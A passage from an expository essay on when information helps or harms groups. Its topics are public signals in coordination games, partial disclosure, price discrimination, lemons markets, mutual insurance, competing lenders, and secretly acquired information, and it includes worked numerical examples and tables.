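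−(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄),

where r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching others. The second part is a contest. A player gains by being closer to the others than most people are, and the rest of the group loses the same amount. These gains and losses cancel out, so the average payoff depends only on how close the players are to the state. If we divide payoffs by 1 − r, each player's expected loss is the average squared distance between their action and the state.

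Each player sees a private signal xᵢ, with its own error, and a public signal y, which is the same for everyone. The private signals have precision β and the public signal has precision α, where precision is 1 divided by the average squared error. A player's best estimate of the state weights the private signal by β/(α + β).

The best response is (1 − r) times the player's estimate of the state plus r times their estimate of the average action. Suppose everyone else gives their private signal a weight of K. A player's own weight should then be

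β/(α + β) · (1 − r + rK),

and in equilibrium this must equal K. Solving for K gives

K = β(1 − r) / [α + β(1 − r)].

This is smaller than β/(α + β), so players rely on the public signal more than its accuracy justifies. They do so because everyone has seen y, whereas nobody else has seen xᵢ, which makes y the better guide to what others will do. Each player's expected loss is K²/β + (1 − K)²/α, or

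[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

The table shows the result for r = 0.75 and β = 1.

| Precision of the public signal | Weight players give it | Weight that would minimise the loss | Expected loss | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.50 |

An announcement with a precision of 0.125 makes every player a third worse off than no announcement would. If they all gave it a weight of 11%, each would be better off, but then any one of them could do better in the contest by moving closer to the announcement.

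In general, making the public signal slightly more precise raises the expected loss if α is below β(1 − r)(2r − 1), which is possible only if r is above one half. With r = 0.75 and β = 1, the limit is 0.125, so the second row of the table is the worst case. As α rises past that, the loss falls, but it stays above 1 until α reaches β(2r − 1), which is 0.5. More precise private signals always help, and so does a more precise public signal if the players have no private ones.

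### How likely is the harm?

The press and other economists read this as a warning to central banks against saying too much, but Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model supports the opposite conclusion. The product (1 − r)(2r − 1) is never more than 1/8, so extra precision can do harm only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as each person's private one. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private forecaster, and Romer and Romer found the Federal Reserve's forecasts more accurate than private ones. Even if the two signals are equally precise, an announcement is better than silence, because β(2r − 1) is always below β. In the table, the announcement lowers the loss from 1 to 0.68.

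Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted both points. They noted that if r is close to 1, an announcement may still need to be nearly as precise as a private signal to be better than no announcement. They also questioned the assumption that errors are independent. People often share a flawed conventional wisdom, and a central bank that gathers their views will pick up the same flaw.

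Their example has two players, r is 0.5, and half of the average squared error in each private signal comes from an error that both players share. The central bank has two signals, one affected by the shared error and one independent of it. If these are equally precise, the bank's best estimate is their average. Publishing that average gives an expected loss of 0.389, while publishing only the independent signal gives 0.347, even though it is half as precise. Both losses are lower than the 0.5 from silence, so the example is about what to announce, not whether to announce anything. Svensson replied that a central bank that averaged the private signals would have a better version of the signal with the shared error. In that case, publishing the best estimate lowers the loss to 0.2.

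### Telling a fraction of the players

These papers compare announcements that reach everyone. Cornand and Heinemann (2006), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, let the announcement reach only a share P of the players. The others rely on their private signals. Recipients now give the announcement a weight of

α / [α + β(1 − rP)],

which is the earlier formula with rP in place of r. With fewer recipients, the announcement is a poorer guide to what the group will do, so each recipient has less reason to overuse it.

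To find the best share, let c = α + β and t = rβP. The average loss falls, compared with informing nobody, by

α/(rβ²) · t(c − 2t)/(c − t)².

This is positive as long as t is below c/2, and setting its derivative to zero gives t = c/3. The best share is therefore

P = (α + β)/(3rβ),

or everyone if this exceeds 1. With r = 0.75, β = 1 and α = 0.125, it is one half.

| Share who hear the announcement | Recipients lose | Others lose | Average loss |
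|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.96 |
| All | 1.33 | – | 1.33 |

On average, telling half the group is much better than telling everyone and slightly better than telling nobody. But the recipients do well mainly because they win the contest against the others, who are worse off than if everyone or nobody had been told. So telling half the group is not a Pareto improvement if the same people always hear the news. If the recipients are chosen at random, each player expects to lose 0.96, which is less than if all or none of them were told.

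The benefit of limiting the audience shrinks quickly as the announcement becomes more precise. When the announcement is as precise as a private signal, which Svensson considered a cautious assumption, it is best to inform 89% of the group, and the average loss is 0.667 instead of 0.68. When it is at least twice as precise as a private signal, everyone should hear it, whatever the value of r. Cornand and Heinemann also proved that a central bank that chooses the best share to inform should never make its announcement deliberately vague.

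They suggest that a bank could reach a limited audience through speeches or selected newspapers. The news might spread further, but recipients would lose their advantage by sharing it. Cornand and Heinemann proved that no recipient would want the whole group to know. In simulations, some recipients gained by telling a few more people, but only if their private signals were more precise than the announcement and very different from it. This reluctance to share helps keep disclosure limited, but it also makes the policy harder to justify. When the announcement is the more precise signal, private banks that are sure to receive it would prefer an even smaller audience than is best for the group.

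### Do the players coordinate too much or too little?

The harm in Morris and Shin's game depends on the contest being zero-sum. Suppose instead that being far from others hurts each player without a matching gain for anyone else, as when firms use incompatible equipment. The payoff becomes −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − rLᵢ. Players have the same best responses as before, so they give the announcement the same weight. But with r = 0.75 and β = 1, an announcement with a precision of 0.125 lowers each player's expected loss by 43% in this game, while it raised it by a third in the original.

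Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, developed a general test that explains the difference. It compares how strongly players coordinate with how strongly they should. The first is how much a player's best response changes when the average action changes by 1, which is r in both games. The second is the value this response would need for equilibrium actions to give the highest average payoff possible when each player can use only their own signals. In the original game, the second value is 0, because the group gains nothing from coordination. In the game with real costs, it is 2r/(1 + r), or about 0.86 when r is 0.75, so players coordinate too little and benefit from a signal that brings their actions closer together.

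*Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2005) explains the right amount of coordination as a trade-off. Errors in public signals shift everyone's actions in the same direction, while errors in private signals make people's actions differ. A group that is hurt more by these differences should rely more on public signals. If players already coordinate as much as they should, more accurate information always raises the average payoff. It can lower the average payoff if players would make the wrong choices even when fully informed, as in an economy whose booms and recessions are wasteful in themselves.

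The test's result depends on the market. When one firm's investment makes other firms' investment more productive, firms coordinate too little, and better public information helps. Hellwig reached a similar conclusion about firms that set prices based on different information. In his model, public announcements always help because they bring prices closer together, while more precise private information can do harm. A central bank therefore can't tell whether its announcements are dangerous just from knowing that firms want to coordinate.

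In *Characterizing Social Value of Information*, Ui and Yoshizawa (2013) classify all games with quadratic payoffs and players in the same position by how public and private information affect the average payoff. They split the variation in players' actions into a part common to everyone and a part specific to each player. More precise information of either kind increases the common part. More precise public information reduces the individual part, while more precise private information can increase or reduce it. The effect on the average payoff depends on how much the group gains or loses from each part, which gives eight types of game.

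| Type | More precise public signal | More precise private signals | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| +I | Always helps | Always helps | Everyone knows the state |
| +II | Helps or hurts | Always helps | Everyone knows the state |
| +III | Helps or hurts | Helps or hurts | Noisy private signals only |
| +IV | Always hurts | Helps or hurts | Noisy private signals only |
| −I | Always hurts | Always hurts | Nobody knows anything |
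| −II | Helps or hurts | Always hurts | Nobody knows anything |
| −III | Helps or hurts | Helps or hurts | Nobody knows anything |
| −IV | Always helps | Helps or hurts | Everyone knows the state |

Morris and Shin's game is type +II. The classification also corrected some of Angeletos and Pavan's results about competing firms by showing that more precise private information can lower the firms' total profits.

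The number of players can change the game's type. When firms that make the same good choose how much to produce, and costs and demand are linear, the game is type +I with two firms, +II with three and +III with four or more. When many firms all learn that demand is high, they expand together and drive the price down. Noisy private signals make their reactions less uniform.

### Telling one investor

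In Ui and Yoshizawa's classification, all players receive signals of the same quality. *Information Design in Smooth Games* (Smolin and Yamashita, 2025) instead allows any signals. In one of its applications, several investors independently decide how much to put into a project of uncertain quality. The project's expected return is highest when one investor learns the quality exactly and the rest learn nothing. This holds whatever the investors believed about the quality beforehand.

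In a small example of this kind of game, three investors choose amounts that add up to A, and each unit invested earns θ − A, where θ is equally likely to be 8 or 16. If nobody knows θ, each invests 3 and expects to earn 9. If only investor 1 knows θ, that investor puts in 1 when θ is 8 and 5 when θ is 16, while the others still invest 3 each.

| Investors who know θ | Each informed investor expects | Each uninformed investor expects | Total |
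|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 | 27 |
| One | 13 | 9 | 31 |
| Two | 10.8 | 9 | 30.6 |
| All three | 10 | – | 30 |

Whoever is informed, the average amount invested is 9 and the average return on each unit is 3, so an investor who always puts in 3 expects 9. Information can raise the expected total return, the average of A(θ − A), only by making A vary with θ, and this total is highest when A rises by half as much as θ. One informed investor makes A respond by exactly this amount. With two informed investors, A rises by two thirds as much as θ, and with three, by three quarters, because each ignores how their own investment lowers the others' returns. If a hundred investors all knew θ, this competition would eliminate about 96% of the gain that one informed investor could bring.

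Telling one investor is a Pareto improvement over telling nobody, but the other two gain nothing, like the uninformed drivers when half the traffic knew the state of the risky road. Each of them also gets 1 less than if all three were told. If a lottery chose who was told, each investor's expected payoff would be 10.33, which is higher than if nobody or everybody were told. Smolin and Yamashita found that if quality is normally distributed, the planner can achieve the same total without a lottery by giving every investor a noisy signal, with errors that cancel out across the group.

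This policy is best for the project's return, but the best number of players to inform depends on the planner's goal. When each player makes a forecast and the planner wants the forecasts to be as polarised as possible, the best policy informs exactly half of the players. Smolin and Yamashita suggest that a media system divided into separate audiences could therefore increase polarisation.

### When some players have more influence than others

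Even when being close to others has real value, an announcement can hurt some players if the players care about different people. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2026) gives an example with three colleagues. Bob and Carol want to match each other. Ann is new and wants to match Bob, but neither Bob nor Carol tries to match her.

Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.2 on matching Bob and 0.8 on matching the state, while Bob and Carol each put 0.95 on matching the other and 0.05 on matching the state. Each player has a private signal with a precision of 1, and the announcement would have a precision of 0.125. Murayama compares telling everyone with telling nobody. We can also use the same model to calculate each player's expected loss when only some of them hear the announcement.

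| Who hears the announcement | Ann loses | Bob loses | Carol loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.20 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Bob | 1.18 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Ann and Bob | 1.02 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Bob and Carol | 1.83 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Everyone | 1.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

When everyone hears the announcement, Bob and Carol give it a weight of 71%, because it helps them match each other. They both gain a lot, but the announcement's errors now push Bob far from the state. Ann must either follow him or let the distance between them grow, so she ends up worse off than if nobody had heard the announcement.

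If only Ann and Bob hear the announcement, all three players do better than if nobody hears it. Bob can't use it to coordinate with Carol, so he gives it a weight of only 11%, and his action becomes a better guide to the state. Ann does best under this arrangement, but Bob and Carol would much prefer that everyone heard the announcement.

Telling everyone reduces the total loss when there is one Ann, but with 26 newcomers who all want to match Bob, their combined losses would outweigh what Bob and Carol gain. Murayama finds more generally that an announcement can lower total welfare when a small, tightly connected core has many followers. But if all players put the same total weight on matching others, a public announcement helps each of them, however large that weight is. Ann may also have a reason to withhold her own signal even when the group would gain from hearing it, because Bob and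 Carol may rely on it too much.

An announcement that reveals the state exactly has no errors to spread. Sezer and Eksin's *Information Preferences of Individual Agents in Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Network Games* compares such an announcement with no announcement in star networks, where one central player interacts with all the others and the others interact only with the centre. If these interactions are weak enough, the centre and the outer players all gain on average. The centre gains more whenever there are more than nine players in total. It can still lose in some cases, for example when the state turns out lower than expected, so a cautious central player might prefer no announcement. The comparison leaves out any part of a player's payoff that depends only on what others do, so it doesn't cover every kind of competition between firms.

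### Bank runs and crowded options

In the games above, each arrangement has one equilibrium. In a bank run there may be several, and telling everyone the same thing can make both the best and the worst of them possible. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) studied what happens when people's signals become more alike but no more accurate, in *Similarity of Information in Games*. In their example, a depositor who leaves her money in a bank of middling health gains 0.5 if the other depositor also stays and loses 0.5 if the other runs. She therefore runs if she thinks the other is more likely to run than to stay.

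Higher correlation between the two signals doesn't always make a large run easier, because it can lead a depositor with a middling signal to think the other depositor is more likely to have good news, which makes her more willing to stay. A more useful measure is how likely each person thinks it is that others saw exactly the same signal. When this rises for every signal, people in a broad class of coordination games become more willing to do what others with their signal do. This may make possible both runs that couldn't happen before and outcomes in which fewer people run. A regulator who expects the worst equilibrium should therefore prefer people to have less similar information, while one who expects the best should prefer it to be more similar. In congestion games, more similar information instead leaves fewer equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy.

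People may also learn that an option exists, as drivers did when they discovered a road. In *Epistemic Horizon Minority Games*, Alpay and Sarıoğlu (2026) studied options that become less valuable as more people choose them. They separate an option's payoff from the effect on the whole group, because the payoff can fall when more people hear of the option even as the group as a whole gains.

Suppose there are two bars, and each gives its customers a payoff of 1 minus the share of people who go there. Everyone knows the first bar, but only a fifth of people know the second. If people go to the better bar they know, those who know both get 0.8 and the rest get 0.2, for an average of 0.32. If another fifth hear of the second bar, its original customers drop to 0.6, the new ones rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and those who still know only the first bar rise to 0.4. The average is then 0.48. If everyone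 hears of it, all get 0.5. Each disclosure lowers the payoff of the people who already knew about the second bar but raises the average.

If the first bar instead gives everyone 0.5 no matter how full it is, telling everyone about the second bar hurts the second bar's original customers and helps nobody. The same thing happened with the two roads when one of them always took the same time.

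## Does informing one side of a market help both sides?

Informing one side helps both if it leads to sales that would not otherwise happen, and hurts both if it makes the other side unwilling to trade. The effect depends largely on what the information is about. A seller who learns about the buyers may offer some of them a lower price, but buyers may have a reason to refuse any price if the seller learns about the goods instead.

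### A seller who learns about the buyers

Suppose a third of buyers value a good at 1, a third at 2 and a third at 3. Each wants one unit, which costs the seller nothing to make. Buyers know their own values, but the seller knows only the shares. Charging 1 would earn the seller 1 per buyer in the market. Charging 2 would earn 4/3, because two thirds would buy, and charging 3 would earn 1. The seller therefore charges 2. The buyers' surplus, which is the value of what they buy minus what they pay, averages 1/3, and all of it goes to those who value the good at 3. Those who value it at 1 go without, although serving them would cost nothing.

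Now suppose the seller can tell one group of buyers apart from the rest. The group contains everyone who values the good at 1 (1/3 of the market), a third of those who value it at 2 (1/9) and a third of those who value it at 3 (1/9). Within the group, charging 1 earns 5/9 and charging 2 earns 4/9, so the price there falls to 1. Among the remaining buyers, charging 2 earns 8/9 and charging 3 earns 6/9, so their price stays at 2. Everyone now buys, and nobody pays more than before.

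| What the seller can tell apart | Prices | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| A group with a third of the 2s and 3s, and all the 1s | 1 and 2 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| A group with half of the 2s and 3s, and all the 1s | 1 and 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Every buyer's value | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 |

The seller and the buyers are all better off when the seller knows a little about what the good is worth to each buyer than when the seller knows nothing. A seller who knows exactly what it is worth to each buyer charges them that amount and keeps all the gains from trade.

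Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, found every combination of profit and surplus that information about buyers can produce. Let π* be the profit from the best single price, and w* the total value of serving every buyer. A profit of π and a surplus of u are possible if and only if

π ≥ π*, u ≥ 0 and π + u ≤ w*.

The seller can always ignore the information, so its profit is at least π*. Buyers can always refuse to buy, so their surplus is at least zero. Profit and surplus together can't exceed w*, the total the good is worth to buyers. In the example, π* is 4/3 and w* is 2, so on a graph the possible combinations of profit and surplus fill a triangle with corners at (4/3, 0), (4/3, 2/3) and (2, 0), where the first number is profit.

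The proof divides the market into groups so that, within each group, the seller would earn the same by setting the price at any buyer's value. The example has three such groups.

- Two thirds of all buyers are in a group where half value the good at 1, a sixth at 2 and a third at 3. Each of the three prices earns 1 per buyer.
- A sixth are in a group where a third value it at 2 and two thirds at 3. Either price earns 2 per buyer.
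- The last sixth all value it at 2.

If the seller charges the lowest value in each group, everyone buys, and buyers get a surplus of 2/3, the largest possible. If the seller charges the highest value in each group, buyers get nothing. Profit is 4/3 either way, so the same information can produce the best or the worst outcome for buyers, depending on how the seller chooses between equally profitable prices. Full information gives the third corner of the triangle, and mixtures of the three give every point inside. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) shows that one group for each price is enough to reach any combination in which the seller earns more than π*.

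This theorem covers every way of dividing the market, including ways that no shop would find by chance. Ordinary divisions, such as by age, often do worse. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1920 result of Arthur Pigou's about two groups with straight-line demand, both of which buy at the single price. Suppose students would buy 6 − p units at a price of p, and other people 10 − p. The best single price is 4, which sells 8 units, for a profit of 32 and a buyers' surplus of 20. A seller who can recognise students charges them 3 and everyone else 5. Sales are still 8 units, but profit rises to 34 and buyers' surplus falls to 17. Students gain, but other buyers lose more. Profit and surplus combined fall because some units go to students who value them less than the people who stopped buying.

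Buyers may also try to get into the cheaper group. Bergemann and colleagues note that the best divisions for buyers must place people with the same value in different groups at random, so a buyer who knows their own value has a reason to misreport it. *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (2026) studies which divisions are still possible if buyers can choose their group. It finds that under these divisions the seller earns exactly π*, while buyers' surplus can range from its original level to w* − π*.

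In the example, when the cheap group contains a third of the buyers with values of 2 and 3, the seller strictly prefers to charge it 1, so one more of these buyers can join without changing the price. More join until the group contains half of them. The seller then earns 2/3 from the group by charging either 1 or 2, and would raise the price to 2 if another high-value buyer joined. The buyers' surplus has risen to 0.67, but the seller no longer gains.

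A regulator may know only the range of buyers' possible values, not how many buyers have each one. Tekdir (2026) studies this case in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*. If values can lie anywhere up to v̄ and the seller earns π, the buyers' surplus is at most π ln(v̄/π), whatever the market and whatever the seller learns. Whatever the seller earns, the surplus cannot exceed v̄/e, or about 1.10 when the highest value is 3. For each of these limits, some market reaches it when the seller charges every buyer the same price, so in the markets most favourable to buyers, the seller needs no information about them.

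### Sellers with several products

When the seller offers more than one version of a good, buyers can't always capture the whole gain. Suppose a streaming service sells a basic and a premium subscription, and both cost nothing to supply. Half its customers value basic at 3 and premium at 4, and the other half value them at 4 and 8. The service earns the most by charging 3 for basic and 7 for premium. The first group buys basic, and the second group, which would get a surplus of 1 from either version, buys premium. Average profit is 5 and average customer surplus is 0.5, while giving everyone premium would create an average value of 6.

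No division of this market can raise the buyers' surplus by the whole missing 0.5 without changing profit, as some division could with a single product. The service will sell premium to everyone in a mixed group at a price of 4 only if at most a quarter of the group are keen customers. Putting as many keen customers as possible into such a group, and the remaining keen customers into a separate group where they pay 8, raises profit to 5.33 and the buyers' surplus to 0.67. The buyers' surplus is highest, at 0.875, with two equal groups, one in which a quarter of the customers are keen and one in which three quarters are. The service then earns a profit of 5, but some customers still get the basic version.

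Haghpanah and Siegel (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, proved that buyers can never capture the whole gain in a market where the seller's best plan is to offer several versions. They assume that everyone prefers the same version and that some buyers value every version more than others do. Their companion paper, *Pareto-Improving Segmentation of Multiproduct Markets*, shows that almost any market where profit maximisation wastes some of the possible value can still be divided into two segments so that the seller and some consumers gain and no consumer loses.

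### A seller who learns about the goods

In the examples so far, what the seller learned didn't change what the good was worth to any buyer. Information about quality is different, because buyers can then infer something about the good from a seller's willingness to sell.

Akerlof (1970) made this argument about used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose a car's quality q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 (Akerlof used 0 to 2). The car is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer, so every sale creates value.

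If neither side knows q, the car is worth 0.5 on average to the owner and 0.75 to the buyer. They trade at some price in between, and their total gain is 0.25 on average. If both know q, they agree on a price between q and 1.5q, and the average total gain is again 0.25.

If only owners know q, there is no trade. At a price of p, owners sell only cars with a quality of p or less, so the average quality of the cars for sale is p/2. Such a car is worth 0.75p to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay p. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then stop selling too. Compared with informing nobody, informing only the owners eliminates the whole gain of 0.25, and informing the buyers as well restores it. If both sides were sharing the gain before, both lose when only the owners are informed.

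Owners can know something about their cars without destroying the market. Suppose each owner knows only which of n equally common grades their car belongs to.

- With two grades, owners value their cars at 0.25 or 0.75 on average. At a price of 0.75 they are all willing to sell, and a random car is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so every car changes hands.
- With three grades, owners value the top grade at 0.83, which is more than a buyer would pay for a random car, so they keep those cars. The other two grades can sell at 0.50, and the total gain falls to 0.11.

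With more grades, at most the two lowest can trade, and the largest possible gain with n grades is 1/n², or 0.01 for ten grades. This pattern is not universal. *Lemonade from Lemons* (Kartik and Zhong, 2023) cites work by Jonathan Levin that identifies the conditions under which trade falls as one side's information improves and the other stays uninformed.

Kartik and Zhong study what can happen when the buyer, the seller, or both may have any information. In their model, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. The table applies this model to the same cars.

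| Who knows what | Price | Share of cars sold | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows anything | 0.75 | All | 0.25 | 0 |
| The buyer knows q | 1.125 | A quarter | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| The buyer knows only whether q is in the top fifth | 0.60 | All | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The seller knows only whether q is in the bottom tenth | 0.55 | All | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A buyer who knows q buys only when the car is worth more than the price. To avoid selling good cars too cheaply, the seller asks for 1.125 and sells only the best quarter. If the buyer instead knows only whether the car is in the top fifth, the seller has two sensible prices. Asking 0.60 sells every car and gains 0.10, while asking 1.35 sells only the top fifth and gains 0.09. The seller chooses 0.60, and both sides do better than when the buyer knows q. But compared with when neither side is informed, the buyer's gain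 comes entirely from the seller.

The last row is more surprising, because informing the seller benefits the buyer. The seller asks for 0.55 whatever the test shows. The buyer would take any higher price as a sign that the car was in the bottom tenth and would refuse. Better cars are worth 0.55 to the seller on average, so a seller with one breaks even at that price and has no profitable alternative. This outcome depends on how buyers interpret a high price. If they were less suspicious, the same information would also support any price up to 0.75.

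Kartik and Zhong proved that, depending on what each side knows, the buyer and seller can end up with any division of the possible gains that leaves both at least as well off as they could guarantee themselves. The buyer can get the entire 0.25, although the seller sets the price. Often, the buyer can get the most only if the seller knows something the buyer doesn't. A privacy rule could therefore leave some customers worse off if it stopped sellers from learning things their customers don't know.

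Akerlof applied his argument to medical insurance, where customers are better informed than insurers. As premiums rise, healthy people drop out, and the remaining customers cost more to insure. He cited a 1956 American survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. The figures fit his theory but are weak evidence for it, because many people had insurance through their jobs and would have lost it when they retired.

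### Two farmers who insure each other

Insurance can also fail because people know too much about the event they want to insure against. Hirshleifer (1971) explained in *The Private and Social Value of Information* how foreknowledge can be valuable to one person and useless or harmful to a community.

Suppose two farmers know that exactly one of them will earn 100 this year and the other nothing, with equal chances. Each farmer's payoff is the square root of their income, so each would rather have 50 for certain than an even chance of 100. If they agree beforehand to share, each has a payoff of √50, or about 7.07. Without an agreement, each expects half of √100, or 5.

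Now suppose one farmer learns the outcome before they make the agreement. She will want to share only if the 100 is going to the other farmer. He knows this, so if she offers, he concludes that the 100 is his and refuses. They never share, and each expects 5. The result is the same if both learn the outcome.

Hirshleifer pointed out that people in this position would pay an outsider not to reveal what will happen. Each farmer would pay up to 25 of their 50, since the remaining 25 would give them a payoff of √25 = 5, the same as they expect if the news comes out.

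A partial forecast does less damage. Suppose a public forecast names the lucky farmer and is right with probability a. The farmers can still insure each other afterwards, but if they do so at fair odds, the one named gets 100a for certain and the other gets 100(1 − a). Before the forecast, each therefore expects

5(√a + √(1 − a)).

Each farmer's expected utility falls as the forecast improves, from 7.07 when it is worthless to 6.83 when it is right 75% of the time, 6.32 at 90% and 5 at 100%. *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) proves a general version for competitive markets. Better information makes everyone worse off if the economy as a whole behaves like a single person who owns all its wealth. That imaginary person is indifferent to the information. In the example, the farmers' combined income is 100 whatever the forecast, so a model of the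 total alone would not show the harm to each farmer.

The harm depends on the news arriving before the agreement. If the farmers have already signed a binding contract, neither loses anything when the outcome becomes known. Contracts that people can walk away from offer less protection. *Risk sharing with private and public information* (2020) studies insurance contracts that are hard to enforce, where people receive private and public signals about their future income. If only one kind of signal is informative, making it more accurate lowers welfare.

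Advance information can still be worth having if it changes what people produce. Suppose a forecast lets the lucky farmer prepare for a larger harvest and earn H instead of 100. If the forecast comes before any agreement, each farmer expects ½√H, which exceeds 7.07 only if H is more than 200, so the forecast must more than double the harvest to outweigh the lost insurance. If it comes after they have agreed to share equally, each gets √(H/2), so any increase in the harvest benefits both, and they would do best to sign the agreement before seeing the forecast.

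In a large market, one person may gain by learning the news first. Hirshleifer imagined a community of identical people who each have 100 units of corn now. Next year, there is a 60% chance that conditions will be good. Each person will have 200 units if they are good and 80 if they are bad. Before any news arrives, people can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out only in good conditions or only in bad ones. With the payoffs he assumed, each person's expected payoff is 9.54.

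| Who learns next year's conditions | Expected payoff of an informed person |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.54 (uninformed) |
| Everyone | 9.54 |
| One person, who trades at the old prices | 10.21 |
| One person, who also profits when the news changes prices | 10.88 |

If everyone learns which claims will pay, prices change but nobody's consumption does, because they are all in the same position and have nothing to exchange. If only one person learns, she can sell the claims that will be worthless and buy the ones that will pay. One person is too small to move the prices, so the market doesn't collapse as it did for the two farmers. But there is no more corn than before, so her gain is other people's loss. People therefore have a reason to spend money finding out things that are no use to the community. They also have a reason to publish what they know once they have bought the claims that will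 rise in price.

### Competing lenders

*Asymmetric Information in Dynamic Lending Games* (Atanasov, Mallmann-Trenn and Ventre, 2026) gives an example in which two competing lenders both gain when information moves from one of them to the other. The lenders might be institutions that lend shares, or firms that rent out equipment or computing capacity. Each lender always knows its own number of available units and may also know its rival's.

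Borrowers arrive at random and want one unit each. They take the lowest fee on offer, choosing a lender at random if the fees are equal. The winning lender receives the fee at once but has one less unit to lend until the borrower returns it. Each lender chooses a fee for every situation it can distinguish, to maximise its expected income over time, with later income counting for less.

In the example, the larger lender owns three units and the smaller owns one. The fee can be 0.75 or 1. On average, two borrowers arrive each period and a loan lasts one period. Income is discounted at a rate of 0.1 per period. Each arrangement has one equilibrium.

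| Who sees the rival's supply | Larger lender earns | Smaller lender earns | Average fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the larger lender | 11.74 | 4.07 | 0.86 |
| Only the smaller lender | 11.95 | 5.46 | 0.95 |

The average fees follow from the model's arrival and return rates, with earlier loans weighted more heavily. Moving the information from the larger lender to the smaller one raises the larger lender's income by about 2% and the smaller lender's by about a third.

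When only the larger lender is informed, the smaller lender has to charge the same fee however much its rival has left. It would lose too many borrowers by charging 1, so it always charges 0.75. The larger lender also charges 0.75 when the smaller lender has its unit available, and charges 1 otherwise.

When only the smaller lender is informed, it charges 0.75 if the larger lender has all three units available, and 1 otherwise. When the larger lender has fewer units available, the smaller one can risk losing the next borrower, because it may soon be the only lender with anything to lend. The larger lender can no longer tell when it has competition, and it does best to always charge 1. The larger lender gains because the smaller one now undercuts it only when all three of the larger lender's units are available.

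The number of loans doesn't change. Borrowers accept either fee, so they get a unit whenever anyone has one, and total lending depends only on how often borrowers arrive and how soon units come back. Atanasov and colleagues proved this for any fees and any information in their model. All the lenders' extra income therefore comes from borrowers, who pay about 10% more in total for the same loans.

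This result compares informing one lender with informing the other, so it doesn't show that both lenders gain compared with informing neither. Atanasov and colleagues' calculations allow that comparison for a different example, in which the larger lender has two units, the smaller has one, three borrowers arrive in each period, and lenders can also charge 0.875.

| Who sees the rival's supply | Larger lender earns | Smaller lender earns | Average fee |
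|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12.38 | 7.04 | 0.951 |
| Only the larger lender | 12.93 | 6.14 | 0.934 |
| Only the smaller lender | 12.38 | 7.28 | 0.962 |
| Both | 12.73 | 6.33 | 0.933 |

Compared with informing neither, informing only the smaller lender is a Pareto improvement for the lenders, but not a strict one, because the larger lender earns the same as before. Informing only the larger lender helps it and hurts the smaller. In this example, moving the information from the larger lender to the smaller costs the larger 0.55, so the mutual gain in the first example is a possibility and not a rule. (When both are informed there are two equilibria, and the table gives the one with the higher total income.)

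The effect also depends on demand. If only one borrower arrives in each period, moving the information to the smaller lender raises its income slightly, from 2.71 to 2.83, but lowers the larger lender's from 5.07 to 4.38. When demand is this low, the larger lender is more often the only one with units to lend, and it earns more if it can recognise when this happens and raise its fee.

Unlike real lenders, the model's lenders can't work out a rival's supply from past fees and loans, and they can't undercut by a tiny amount because only two or three fees are allowed. Related work suggests that one-sided information can also help competitors in less restricted settings. Atanasov and colleagues cite a study by Garcia, Janssen and Shopova in which firms do draw conclusions about their rivals' remaining supply. In that model, a firm that discloses its own supply can raise profits, sometimes by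 more than if both firms did.

Atanasov and colleagues' comparison includes only the lenders as players, just as a model of rent-setting software would include only the landlords. If borrowers are also counted, no change in who sees the supply can be a Pareto improvement, because the number of loans is fixed and every gain to the lenders as a group is an equal loss to the borrowers. In both examples, the arrangement with the highest total income for the lenders is also the most expensive for the borrowers. A data service that answers only to lenders would have a reason to choose that arrangement.

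## Does the harm come from knowing, or from being known to know?

In the card game, player 1 loses only because player 2 knows that player 1 has seen the card. If player 1 sees the card while player 2 is sure that nobody has looked, player 1 wins $6 every time, instead of the $3 expected without looking. In general, a player who learns more without the others noticing can't lose by it in equilibrium, though the others can. If the others can see who is informed, the informed player can lose too, so a player may gain by publicly refusing information.

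### Looking at the card in secret

Neyman objected that the usual examples in which information hurts compare equilibria of two different games. In one, everyone knows that player 1 is ignorant, and in the other, that player 1 is informed. Player 1's knowledge and player 2's beliefs about it both change, so the comparison can't show which change causes the harm. Neyman placed both possibilities inside one larger game and proved that the player who receives the extra information can't be worse off in equilibrium.

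In the card game, suppose player 1 sees the card with probability p. Player 2 knows p, but not whether player 1 has seen the card. Player 1 names the true colour after seeing the card and otherwise is right half the time, so the guess is right with probability (1 + p)/2. As before, player 2 copies the guess if this probability is more than 2/3, which means p is more than 1/3.

| Chance that player 1 has looked | Player 1 gets if informed | Player 1 expects if uninformed | Player 2 expects on average |
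|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| 20% | $6 | $3 | $2.40 |
| 50% | $2 | $2 | $2 |

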